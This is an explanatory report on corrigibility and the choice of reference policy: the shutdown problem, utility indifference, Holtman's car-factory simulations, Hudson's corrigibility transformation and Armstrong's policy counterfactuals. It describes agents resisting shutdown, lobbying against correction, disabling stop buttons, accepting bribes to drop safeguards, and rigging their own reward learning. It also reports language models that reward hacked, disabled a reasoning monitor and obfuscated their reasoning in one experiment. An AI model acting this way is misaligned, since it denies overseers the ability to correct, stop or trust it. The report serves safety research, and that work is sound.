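# How the choice of reference policy shapes counterfactual corrigibility schemes

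## Corrigibility and the idea of a reference policy

An artificial agent is corrigible if it does not resist or manipulate attempts to repair it, change its goals or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion to AI research and defined it by four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

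Many proposals for building a corrigible agent compare what the agent does with what would have happened if it had acted under a different rule, such as doing nothing, following a fixed script, acting at random, or imitating people. That other rule is the reference policy, also called a baseline or default policy. Much of what the agent has reason to do depends on which reference policy its designers choose.

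Corrigibility schemes are needed because an agent that maximises some measure of success will usually score higher if it keeps running and keeps its present goal, so a shutdown or a new goal counts as a loss. As Soares and colleagues point out, this holds even for an agent that knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it still evaluates the change by the goal it has. Today's language models mostly stop on request. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests with a checkable signature into recorded tasks, and seven models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases across three settings.

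### Policies, rewards and counterfactuals

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) represents it as a function π that takes the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and returns a probability for each available action. A thermostat has a simple policy of heating only when the temperature is below 19 degrees. A policy can also be random, such as tossing a coin at every junction to choose a direction.

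A reward is a number that scores what happens. Soares and colleagues use the term utility, which plays the same role here. Since the agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will lead to, it uses expected value, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. If a coin toss gives a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value is a maximiser.

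The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes counterfactuals as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities. The counterfactuals that matter for corrigibility concern what would have happened if the agent had followed the reference policy. This hypothetical course of events is the reference world. Nobody observes it, so someone, usually the agent itself, has to work it out from a model of how the environment responds to actions.

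### The shutdown problem

It is easy to make a simple machine stop at the press of a button. The trouble starts with a system capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a second system that has no button. Soares and colleagues study this in a model with three steps. The agent acts; the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which; the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U<sub>N</sub>, a first and possibly flawed attempt at writing down their goals, and another, U<sub>S</sub>, that rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

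1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

Requirements 2 and 3 are hard to meet together. The obvious way to combine the functions is to use U<sub>N</sub> when the button stays unpressed and to give a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses it. Soares and colleagues prove that if this reward is too low, the agent will sacrifice some utility to make a press less likely, and if it is too high, the agent will sacrifice some utility to make a press more likely. The second case could be quite dangerous, because an agent that cannot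 reach its own button might deliberately do harm to frighten the programmers into pressing it. Requirement 5 is meant to exclude agents that are safe only because they are useless.

The 2015 paper offers no function that meets all five, and its concluding sections describe the field as wide open. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) reviewed the algorithms others had proposed since then and found that none satisfied all the criteria in the original definition of corrigibility.

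The shutdown problem may not need to be this demanding. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's version asks for agents that shut down when a button is pressed, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) changes this version in three ways. First, the requirements to shut down and not to prevent shutdown requests apply only in specified circumstances C, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. In arguments about existential risk, C covers the cases in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Second, any request to shut down counts, with or without a button. Third, the agent may try to cause shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

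Thorstad then argues that the leading arguments fail to show that even this narrower problem is difficult. An agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences. A shutdown request also gives the agent some reason to think that continuing will end badly, so it may come to favour stopping on the basis of its own goals. This idea underlies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the agent is uncertain what the human values and learns it from the human's behaviour.

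The scope of the reply depends on whether the agent has roughly the right idea of what humans could value. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built some small games in which the agent may have the wrong idea. With probability 0.1, the agent's version of the human's reward function contains a sign error that the agent doesn't know about. Independently, the human's values take one of two forms with equal probability. The error does harm under only one of these forms, so in 5% of cases the agent causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and since no play of the game can earn more than 2, the human loses on average whatever instructions they give. Adding a shutdown option does not help, because the faulty agent sees no reason to use it. Hard-wiring the agent to obey a shutdown instruction does help, and the human can then secure an average of 0.9. But when Carey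 adds a path around the state in which the shutdown button works, the faulty agent takes that path, and the human again loses on average.

Thorstad's argument is relevant to how likely such agents are, while Carey's games are about what happens if one exists anyway, which is the situation a stop button is for.

### The stop-button example

The comparisons that follow use a stop-button example invented for this report, in which an agent makes a single choice. The agent has a job to do, and an operator has a button that stops the job. The agent may work openly, cover the button and then work, or do nothing. The job has a fault with probability 1/2, in which case the operator presses the button. A finished job gives the agent a reward of 10, even if it has a fault. A stopped or unstarted job gives 0, and covering the button subtracts 1. The agent must choose before it knows whether there is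 a fault.

| Action | Reward if no fault | Reward if fault | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Cover the button, then work | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plain maximiser covers the button, and would do so for any penalty below 5, because the operator would otherwise stop half of all jobs.

The reward is flawed because it gives full credit for a faulty job. Designers who could describe every fault in advance would write the faults into the reward and would have much less need of a button. A scheme therefore has to leave the reward as it is and add something that makes working openly score highest. It fails if using the cover still scores highest, or if it overshoots and doing nothing scores highest, which breaks requirement 5. The example has no subagents and no action that provokes a button press, so a scheme that passes here may still break requirements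 3 and 4.

### Why designers turn to comparison

The natural first remedy is to penalize the agent for covering the button. A penalty of 5 reduces the value of covering it from 9 to 4, below the 5 for working openly. This is enough if the agent has only the three actions in the example. But suppose it could also distract the operator for the length of the job, which would reduce the job's value by 1.5, to 8.5. The penalty for covering the button would not apply, so the agent would prefer distraction to working openly. The designers could penalize distraction too, but the agent might then find another action they had not penalized.

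*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, names this pattern. Its main example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. If the designers forbid it to administer heroin, it is likely to find another chemical with much the same effect. Listing forbidden actions can work when there are few enough possibilities to check, as in noughts and crosses, but designers can't count on that in the real world. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for another reason. An agent penalised for deception still benefits when its programmers hold false beliefs, and it now also benefits from finding ways to cause those beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues consider it a mistake to run that search at all, even if the designers expect it to fail.

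Paying the agent to accept a stop raises a different problem, which is setting the right payment. With a fixed payment c for a stopped job, working openly is worth 5 + c/2, which equals the value of covering the button when c = 8. If c is above 10, a stopped job pays more than a finished one, so an agent that could provoke a button press would gain by doing so. A payment between 8 and 10 would remove the incentive to cover the button without creating one to provoke a press, but finding that range requires knowing what the job pays and what a cover costs, and both may change while the agent is working.

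Comparing an agent's behaviour with a reference policy could replace the list, or the hand-picked number, with one general rule. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want agents that avoid needless disruption without anyone having to penalise each possible disruption explicitly. They focus on side effects in general, such as broken vases, but covering a stop button is also a side effect, and much of the theory of reference policies comes from this line of work. Armstrong and O'Rourke see another advantage in their methods, which make fairly simple changes to a reward and which designers could apply even to a reward too complex for any human to understand fully.

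Using a reference policy does not automatically avoid the objection to penalties. The scheme still penalizes the agent for departing from the reference, and the agent may still gain from departures that the comparison does not capture.

### What a reference policy is for, and what to ask of it

Designers have put reference policies to four uses:

- To set compensation: indifference methods, which change the reward so that the agent gains nothing by making a correction more or less likely, pay a stopped agent what it would have expected to earn had it gone on working.
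- To settle what the human would have said: Armstrong and O'Rourke let the reward depend on whether an event, such as an approval, would have happened under a default policy π<sub>0</sub>, so that the agent cannot shift the answer by what it actually does.
- To anchor a penalty or a minimum standard: the impact penalties that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, survey charge the agent for its distance from the state that a "default" or "safe" policy would have produced, while Carey and Everitt compare the human's expected utility if the agent carries on with their expected utility if it shuts down.
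- To supply a distribution of behaviour to stay near: Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, picks at random from the best few per cent of a range of actions, weighted for example by how likely a human is to take them.

These schemes have little in common beyond using a reference policy, but the same three questions apply to each: which policy is the reference, where does it branch off from actual events, and what must someone know to compute the reference world?

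Even "doing nothing" is ambiguous as a reference policy. Krakovna and colleagues note that some earlier work takes it to mean that nobody ever switches the system on. They instead repeat a null action, which has the same effect as the agent being off for one time step. The two policies can lead to different outcomes because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, an idle machine's presence may influence its surroundings. Doing nothing can also be harmful. If the agent is driving a car on a motorway, the null action probably ends in a crash, and penalizing the agent for deviating from that outcome doesn't make anyone safer.

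The branching point is the moment when the reference policy hypothetically takes over. It can be the start, or it can be the latest step, so that the reference world shares the agent's whole past except for its last action. Suppose the reference policy in the stop-button example is to do nothing. If it takes over at the start, the button in the reference world has no cover. If it takes over just after the agent has fitted the cover, the button is covered in both worlds, so the act shows up only in a comparison made at the step when the agent covers the button. The branching point also affects what the agent does after finishing its task. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which applies the same baseline policy both ways, branching from the start gives the agent a reason to undo its effects, sometimes including those its designers wanted, while branching at each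 step removes that reason even when undoing an effect would prevent damage.

In the example, the payoffs and the chance of a fault are given, but a real designer has neither. Soares and colleagues warn that their compensation depends on the expected utility of continuing if the button is not pressed, which may be unknown when the programmers build the agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke's calculation requires a model of how the world responds to each action and a probability for each possible initial state, which the agent infers from its history. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that even the simplest reference, a world in which the agent never acted, requires counterfactual reasoning, since the agent is in fact switched on. Where doing nothing is dangerous, as on the motorway, the designers need another policy that they already know is safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts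 could write one, but add that this can take a long time and is not always feasible.

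## Comparing with a world in which the correction never comes

Several schemes replace a hand-picked reward for accepting a stop with a comparison that the agent calculates itself. In all of them, the reference policy is the agent's best policy for its original goal, and in the reference world the agent keeps pursuing that goal because no correction arrives or takes effect.

### Utility indifference

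Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest sign of defection. The threat does little if the AI can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it would have no reason to disarm the guard, because doing so would add ways for its plan to fail.

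Setting the two values equal by hand would require knowing what the AI stands to gain from defecting. Armstrong's method avoids this. Let X be a chance event with outcomes 1 and 0, where outcome 1 sets off the explosives with very high probability. Among all the possible worlds that share a history up to X, let U(E<sub>1</sub>) be the average utility of those in which X comes out as 1, and U(E<sub>0</sub>) the average for the rest. In the worlds where X comes out as 1, a new utility v replaces the old utility u:

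v = u − U(E<sub>1</sub>) + U(E<sub>0</sub>)

Elsewhere, v equals u. The two averages now agree for every history, and Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X do not depend on the probability of outcome 1. To apply the method, the designers must be able to read and change u.

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a button that people press. After a press, the agent's utility is U<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down, plus a correction that depends on the action a that the agent took beforehand:

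f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a]

Here E stands for expected value and the vertical bar for "given that". The correction adds the value the agent would expect from its normal goal if nobody pressed, and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Each action is then worth E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a], whether or not a press follows. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down after a press, and that beforehand it will not give up any U<sub>N</sub> to make a press more or less likely. The correction has to change with the agent's prospects. If an agent starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, it has more to lose from a shutdown than before, and a fixed correction would then be too small to keep it indifferent.

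In the stop-button example, the agent gets 10 for working openly if nobody stops the job. It therefore gets 10 if the job is stopped as well, which raises the value of working openly from 5 to 10. Covering the button is still worth 9, because nobody can then press it and there is nothing to compensate for. Doing nothing is still worth 0, so the agent's best choice is to work openly.

However, the agent ignores the risk of a stop, so it leaves the button uncovered only because of the cover's price. If the cover were free, both actions would be worth 10 and the agent might take either. If the cover also kept rain off the machine and so added 0.5 to the value of the job, covering would be worth 10.5. The agent would then cover the button because of the rain, but the operator would still lose the use of the button.

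### Bad incentives that remain

The bonus in the correction is an average over the cases in which nobody presses the button, and an agent can raise that average by changing which cases those are. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The average over the unpressed cases is then 10, and the agent receives 10 in compensation after tails as well. It therefore builds the arm, which breaks requirement 3. An agent that can't reach its button might instead do harm whenever it gets a low payoff, so that someone presses the button.

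The stop-button example avoids this problem only because a faulty job gives the agent the same reward as a sound one. If the reward for a faulty job were 4, the operator would still let only sound jobs finish, so the agent would receive 10 for a stopped job that would have given it 4 if it had finished.

Subtracting the utility the agent expects from shutting down also causes trouble, because it cancels the penalty for shutting down badly. Suppose that a safe stop requires a brake, that maintaining the brake reduces the agent's utility by 0.1, and that U<sub>S</sub> subtracts 1,000 for a stop without one. The agent lets the brake fail, because the correction cancels the full 1,000, so working openly is worth 10 without the brake and 9.9 with it. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery and will not accept the slightest inconvenience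 to make the machinery respond to a shutdown command. Carey and Everitt add that an indifferent agent has no particular reason to make sure the instructions it receives are correct.

Soares and colleagues thought that replacing conditional averages with counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about the neglected machinery, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to indifference.

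### Holtman's balancing term

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people and so have a motive to manipulate that learning. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, credits that paper with the insight that the agent can compute the balancing term itself when the button is pressed. Holtman used a simulated car factory to find out which computation works.

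The factory runs for 25 steps, and in each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. An electric car always earns 1. A petrol car earns 2 until the people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. Without lobbying, they press it at the end of step 6. The agent can also build one fewer petrol car and use the effort to lobby, which moves the button press earlier or later by a number of steps called its lobbying power. The simulated agent knows exactly how its world works and always finds the best plan.

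Without compensation, the agent lobbied for delay at every nonzero level of power Holtman tried. With a power of 2, lobbying in every second step was enough to delay the press indefinitely. Holtman also tried setting the compensation by hand. At a power of 0.6, a reward of 2 for each electric car built after the press stopped the lobbying. With a reward of 1.5, the agent lobbied for a later press, and with 2.5, for an earlier one.

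Holtman's balancing term replaces the hand-set payment. When the people press the button in state x, the agent receives

f<sub>c</sub>(x) = V<sub>N</sub>(x) − V<sub>S</sub>(x)

where V<sub>N</sub>(x) is what an agent with the normal goal could expect to earn from x onwards, and V<sub>S</sub>(x) is what an agent with the post-press goal could expect. With this term the agent never lobbied at any of the five levels of power shown, from 0.2 to 5, and the press came after step 6 each time.

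V<sub>N</sub>(x) starts from the state the agent is actually in when the button is pressed. The agent can't inflate it by arranging for a press in all the bad cases, since a bad state has a low V<sub>N</sub>. If a faulty job in the stop-button example were worth 4, an agent stopped on that job would get 4. Working openly would then be worth 7 on average and covering the button 6, and the difference of 1 would again be what the agent gives up to cover the button.

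Holtman tested this with a version of the coin and the arm. The agent could gamble one step's production, building 20 cars if it won and none if it lost, and a loss also triggered an arm that pressed the button. With the correction from Soares and colleagues, the agent gambled at every probability of winning tested, from 0.3 to 0.7. With Holtman's term, it declined at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled above that, the same choices it would have made without the arm. The term still gave it no reason to avoid a gamble that came with a device for pressing its button. The arm required no resources in this simulation, and Holtman's answer is to make sure that such devices do.

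The effect on production also determines whether the agent presses or disables the button itself. Holtman varied how much doing so changed production during that step. If production fell by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If production stayed the same, it was indifferent, and if production rose by 1%, it pressed or disabled the button. Holtman therefore proposes engineering measures so that disabling the button would take substantial resources. For example, a remote centre could keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and the agent would treat silence as a press. The agent would then have to break the encryption or steal the key to disable the button.

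Planning for a world without a correction also distorts the agent's investments. In one run, the agent spent step 6 upgrading the petrol line, although the press came immediately afterwards and it never used the upgrade. In another, it refused to give up one petrol car to stop a process that would later destroy its ability to build electric ones. After the press, it built electric cars for a few steps and then nothing. Holtman repaired this with a penalty of 10,000 for any state from which an agent with the post-press goal could earn less than a set minimum. The agent then gave up the car to stop the process, and it also stopped building a second petrol line under a subagent that couldn't process a stop signal. The penalty would not prevent it from building an unstoppable subagent that makes only petrol engines, because the post-press goal counts finished cars. For that case, Holtman relies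 on the expectation that a capable agent will want to keep control of its subagents for its own purposes.

While trying to prove the design correct, Holtman found that the agent could manipulate the comparison. The compensation grows as V<sub>S</sub> falls, so the agent gains by building a device that would sabotage electric-car production if it detected the pure post-press goal in the agent's core. The device never goes off in reality, because the agent's core always holds the combined reward. It goes off only in the imagined future from which the agent computes V<sub>S</sub>, where the core holds the pure post-press goal, and this lowers V<sub>S</sub>. Holtman's improved term keeps the combined reward in the core in both imagined futures, so the device would not go off in either.

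If the agent can rewrite itself, it also has to keep the compensation in place. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, and they suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the post-change reward to make the correction more stable. Holtman's agent generally avoided material changes to its reward function, but it would remove its balancing term in exchange for enough extra petrol cars. It refused an offer of four and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number required to 5,006. Holtman warns against setting this penalty too high, since the agent might then devote a lot of its resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter its reward.

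Holtman's proofs of corrigibility cover worlds with no such briber and no other force strong enough to corrupt the reward function. Within those limits, Holtman considers all five requirements met, although the fourth, on subagents, depends on the expectation about control rather than a proof. Carey and Everitt classify Holtman's design as a form of utility indifference and count it among the algorithms that fall short.

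### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses nearly the same reference world but does not compensate the agent after a stop. The agent gets its whole reward when it chooses an action, before anyone can interrupt it. The method turns an existing goal into a new one in four steps:

1. The agent gains the ability to refuse corrections at no cost. Every choice now consists of a base action a, such as working openly, and a bit i. The version a<sub>0</sub> refuses any update that arrives through the designated channels during the action, and a<sub>1</sub> accepts it. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to pay for another way of preventing updates.
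2. The agent cares only about the reward for its present choice and gives no weight to later rewards. It therefore has no reason to protect its goal for the sake of future reward.
3. The reward for choosing a is the total that the original goal could expect if the agent took a, refused any update and went on pursuing the original goal. The agent gets this amount whether or not it actually refuses.
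4. A constant bonus δ, greater than zero, goes to every choice that accepts updates.

In a state s, the reward for choosing a<sub>i</sub> is

R<sub>C</sub>(s, a<sub>i</sub>, s′) = Q(s, a<sub>0</sub>) + δ · 1[i = 1]

Q(s, a<sub>0</sub>) is the expected total from step 3, and 1[i = 1] equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. The next state s′ does not appear on the right-hand side, so nothing that happens after the choice can change the reward.

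In the stop-button example, an agent that works openly and refuses to stop always finishes the job, so Q is 10. Q is 9 for covering the button and 0 for doing nothing. The table compares the resulting values with those for the plain maximiser and an agent under utility indifference.

| Action | Plain maximiser | Utility indifference | Hudson, accepting a stop | Hudson, refusing a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
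| Work openly | 5 | 10 | 10 + δ | 10 |
| Cover the button, then work | 9 | 9 | 9 + δ | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | δ | 0 |

The agent works openly and accepts a stop if one comes, however small δ is. A large δ does no harm either. The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept a stop, whether or not the operator presses the button, so it gains nothing by provoking a press.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would always be the same with or without a guarantee that the goal would survive every update through the designated channels. According to Theorem 3.1, the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any "basic" goal, meaning one that attaches no value of its own to which goal the agent has. The theorem also establishes that the new goal does not reduce performance, in the sense that the transformed agent can take the same base actions as the original agent and,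 up to the first update request, can expect to earn just as much by the original measure.

The performance result depends on Condition 1, which is roughly that an action has the same effects on the environment whatever the agent's internal goal. The condition fails if people can read the agent's goal and treat the agent differently because of it. Hudson expects most violations to favour the transformed agent, since people are probably more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct.

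### Hudson's experiments

In the first of two gridworlds, an agent had to reach a target by crossing two tiles, each of which had a 90% chance of shutting it down unless the agent had pressed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was a designated channel for shutdown, and Hudson wanted the agent to accept shutdown from that tile and disable the other. The experiment compared the transformed agent with a standard reinforcement learner, two learners rewarded for accepting shutdown (one with a small reward, the other with a large one), and a learner that could not refuse shutdown. Hudson trained each version 64 times.

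With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the tile would trigger one. None of the other versions reached 10%. The learner that could not refuse behaved much like the maximiser with the cover. It pressed the button that disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs and never accepted a shutdown. When the undesignated tile was already off, it pressed the button in 80% of runs. This supports the first step of the transformation, since removing the option to refuse led the agent to avoid shutdown in a worse way.

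The second gridworld contained ripe and unripe fruit, each worth 1 to the agent. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. Hudson wanted the agent to ignore the supervision while picking and to accept the update when it came. The transformed agent accepted between 95% and 98% of updates, depending on how plentiful the fruit was, while the standard learner accepted about 5%. Agents that could not refuse updates mostly avoided supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. Agents with this reward also often passed up a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one.

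The third experiment applied the idea to language models through prompts alone. Hudson gave Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo 64 programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, where no honest solution can pass the tests. The prompt told the models to pass by reward hacking, or exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem. It also told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected this intention. One version offered no way to disable the monitor, and another supplied a command to do so. A third version, for the transformed goal, also supplied the command but told the models to think and write as though they would use it "without actually disabling the monitor". A fourth model, Qwen3.5-122B, served as the monitor and also judged whether the models had tried to obfuscate their reasoning.

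| Average over three models | No way to disable | Can disable | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabling the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Attempted obfuscation | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. When they had the command, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor in every task, Kimi-K2.5 in 87.5% of tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused, in 32.8%. Nearly all of the obfuscation came from Kimi-K2.5. The obfuscation didn't help, as the monitor caught almost every hack under every prompt.

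These results are weaker evidence for the transformation than the gridworlds are. The prompt for the transformed goal told the models not to disable the monitor, so the fall from 73.4% to 1.0% may mostly show that they follow instructions. The drop in obfuscation is more interesting, because a model that reasons as though nobody will be watching has no need to hide anything. But the same prompt left out an instruction to avoid getting caught, which could explain some of the drop. Hudson expects that applying the transformation in training would make the behaviour more robust, but leaves testing this to further experiments.

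### What this reference leaves in place

The reward hacking barely changed because the transformation isn't meant to change it. The reference world contains the original agent with its original goal, so the agent still has reason to do whatever harm serves that goal. It only stops resisting when someone intervenes. Hudson acknowledges that a lot of damage can happen before anyone asks for an update.

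Taking the correction out of the agent's calculations can make its behaviour worse. Suppose the agent in the stop-button example has no cover, but can do the job by a fast method that is worth 12 and causes a fault 99 times in 100. The operator would stop nearly every fast job, so a plain maximiser expects only 0.12 from the fast method and works at normal speed for an expected 5. Under utility indifference, Holtman's term or Hudson's transformation, the fast method beats normal work by 2, because a stop no longer counts as a loss. The agent therefore chooses the fast method every time and relies on the operator to catch the faults. The operator can still stop the agent, but the prospect of being stopped no longer deters it from using the fast method. Hudson's fruit-picking agent behaves this way by design, since it is supposed to pick supervised fruit as readily as any other.

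Like the indifferent agent, Hudson's agent has no reason to avoid covering the button if doing so loses it no value. Hudson concedes in a footnote that the transformation does not strictly discourage such ways of preventing updates, so designers have to ensure that disrupting the update channel loses the agent at least a little value. Without such a loss, working openly and covering the button are both worth 10 + δ. If the cover also keeps the rain off and adds 0.5, the agent prefers to cover the button. This is consistent with Theorem 3.1, because the agent would want the rain cover even if its goal were certain to survive. The goal therefore still counts as corrigible by Hudson's definition, even though the operator can no longer reach the button. Hudson notes that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests combining the transformation with methods that make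 agents act conservatively.

Hudson's recursive version lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its subagents too. It subtracts a large penalty from the original goal for any action that creates an agent without a recursively corrigible goal, then applies the transformation to the penalised goal. This requires the designers to also know which actions to penalise. Hudson does not attempt a full definition, but suggests that in the short term they could list actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This brings back the difficulty with lists of forbidden actions.

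The agent must also predict what would happen if it refused. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome, so the agent can learn about both from either one. When an update does arrive, it can learn about refusal only from cases in which it refuses. Before the main training in the first gridworld, Hudson's agents went through 512 episodes in which they always refused shutdown. Such training is harmless in a gridworld, but in a real system developers would have to either let the agent override its operators while it learns or trust its predictions about a situation it has never been in.

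Thornley has proposed a scheme that needs no reference world. As Hudson describes it, Thornley's agent compares only histories of the same length, so it has no reason to give anything up to lengthen its history by avoiding shutdown. In the stop-button example, among histories in which the job runs to the end, working openly yields 10 and covering the button yields 9, so the agent works openly. Covering the button makes a full-length history more likely, but the agent gives this no weight. Hudson objects that the scheme can reduce performance and does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain. A defender of Thornley could reply that the performance objection also applies to Hudson's agent, which plans as though no stop will ever take effect and would choose the fast method in the example above. Hudson's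 theorem does not count this as a loss because it measures performance only up to the first request for an update.

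## Using a fixed default policy to settle what the human would have said

Utility indifference and the methods that followed it ensure that the agent neither gains nor loses from being corrected. Another approach lets people decide what the agent should pursue, but counts only the decision they would have made if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent can still pressure or trick someone into a different decision, but this doesn't change its reward.

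*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it was. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. They could instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written in the next hour if nobody had turned the agent on. Writing its own note then gains the agent nothing, because the note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

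### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues model a learning process as a rule that takes the agent's complete history and returns a probability for each reward function the agent might end up with. Weighting the reward functions by these probabilities gives an expected reward function. The process is riggable if, at some point in the history, the agent can change this expectation by choosing one policy over another, and unriggable otherwise.

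The process is uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the environment. For each possible environment μ there is a probability P(R | μ) that R is the right reward function, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a robot must become either a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1, and the first parent it asks decides which. If the robot knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If the parents always agree, the robot can only discover their answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the chance of "banker" is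 1/2 whichever parent the robot asks, so the process is unriggable. The robot can still influence it, because its choice of parent determines the result whenever the parents disagree.

Rigging can lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The robot that knows both answers in advance still asks her, because its reward is then 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than it would get as a doctor.

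An unriggable process leaves room for manipulation too. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards for a white win and a black win without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains from the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

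*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that unriggability can also rest on a coincidence. If the robot finds one parent's diary, it may no longer think both parents are equally likely to say "banker", and it again has a reason to ask one and avoid the other. If the parents had agreed on a career beforehand, the diary would change what the robot expected to hear from both, and it would still have nothing to gain from choosing which parent to ask.

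### The policy counterfactual

Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual turns an event that the agent could rig into one that it cannot. Let X be the event on which the reward should depend, such as a person's approval, and let π<sub>0</sub> be the default policy. The method replaces X with the event Y that X would have happened if the agent had followed π<sub>0</sub>. The agent calculates the probability of Y in three steps:

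1. For each state s in which the environment might have started, it works out how likely X would be if it followed π<sub>0</sub> from the beginning. Call this I<sub>X</sub>(π<sub>0</sub>, s).
2. From its actual history h, it infers the probability P(s | h) of each starting state.
3. It averages the results of the first step, weighted by the probabilities from the second:

I<sub>Y</sub>(h) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | h) · I<sub>X</sub>(π<sub>0</sub>, s)

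If R<sub>yes</sub> is the reward that should apply when X happens and R<sub>no</sub> the reward that should apply when it doesn't, the agent maximises

R = I<sub>Y</sub> · R<sub>yes</sub> + (1 − I<sub>Y</sub>) · R<sub>no</sub>

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that Y is unriggable. The result of the first step depends on the default policy, whatever the agent does. The probabilities in the second step change as the agent learns more, but no action can shift them on average, because the starting state is in the past and the agent can only find out more about it. For example, if the agent assigns probability 2/3 to someone being an adult, checking their ID will raise this to 1 with probability 2/3 and lower it to 0 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 2/3.

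Their main example is a robot at a concert. Half the people who arrive are adults, and the robot can guess from someone's looks whether they are an adult, with two-thirds accuracy. At the door, it can give a person a wristband, refuse one, or check their ID, which loses it 1 point. Humans later check 1% of the people and correct any mistakes, and the robot loses 1 point for each correction. At the bar, it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. A robot that maximises its total points gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell them drinks. This earns it 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look like adults.

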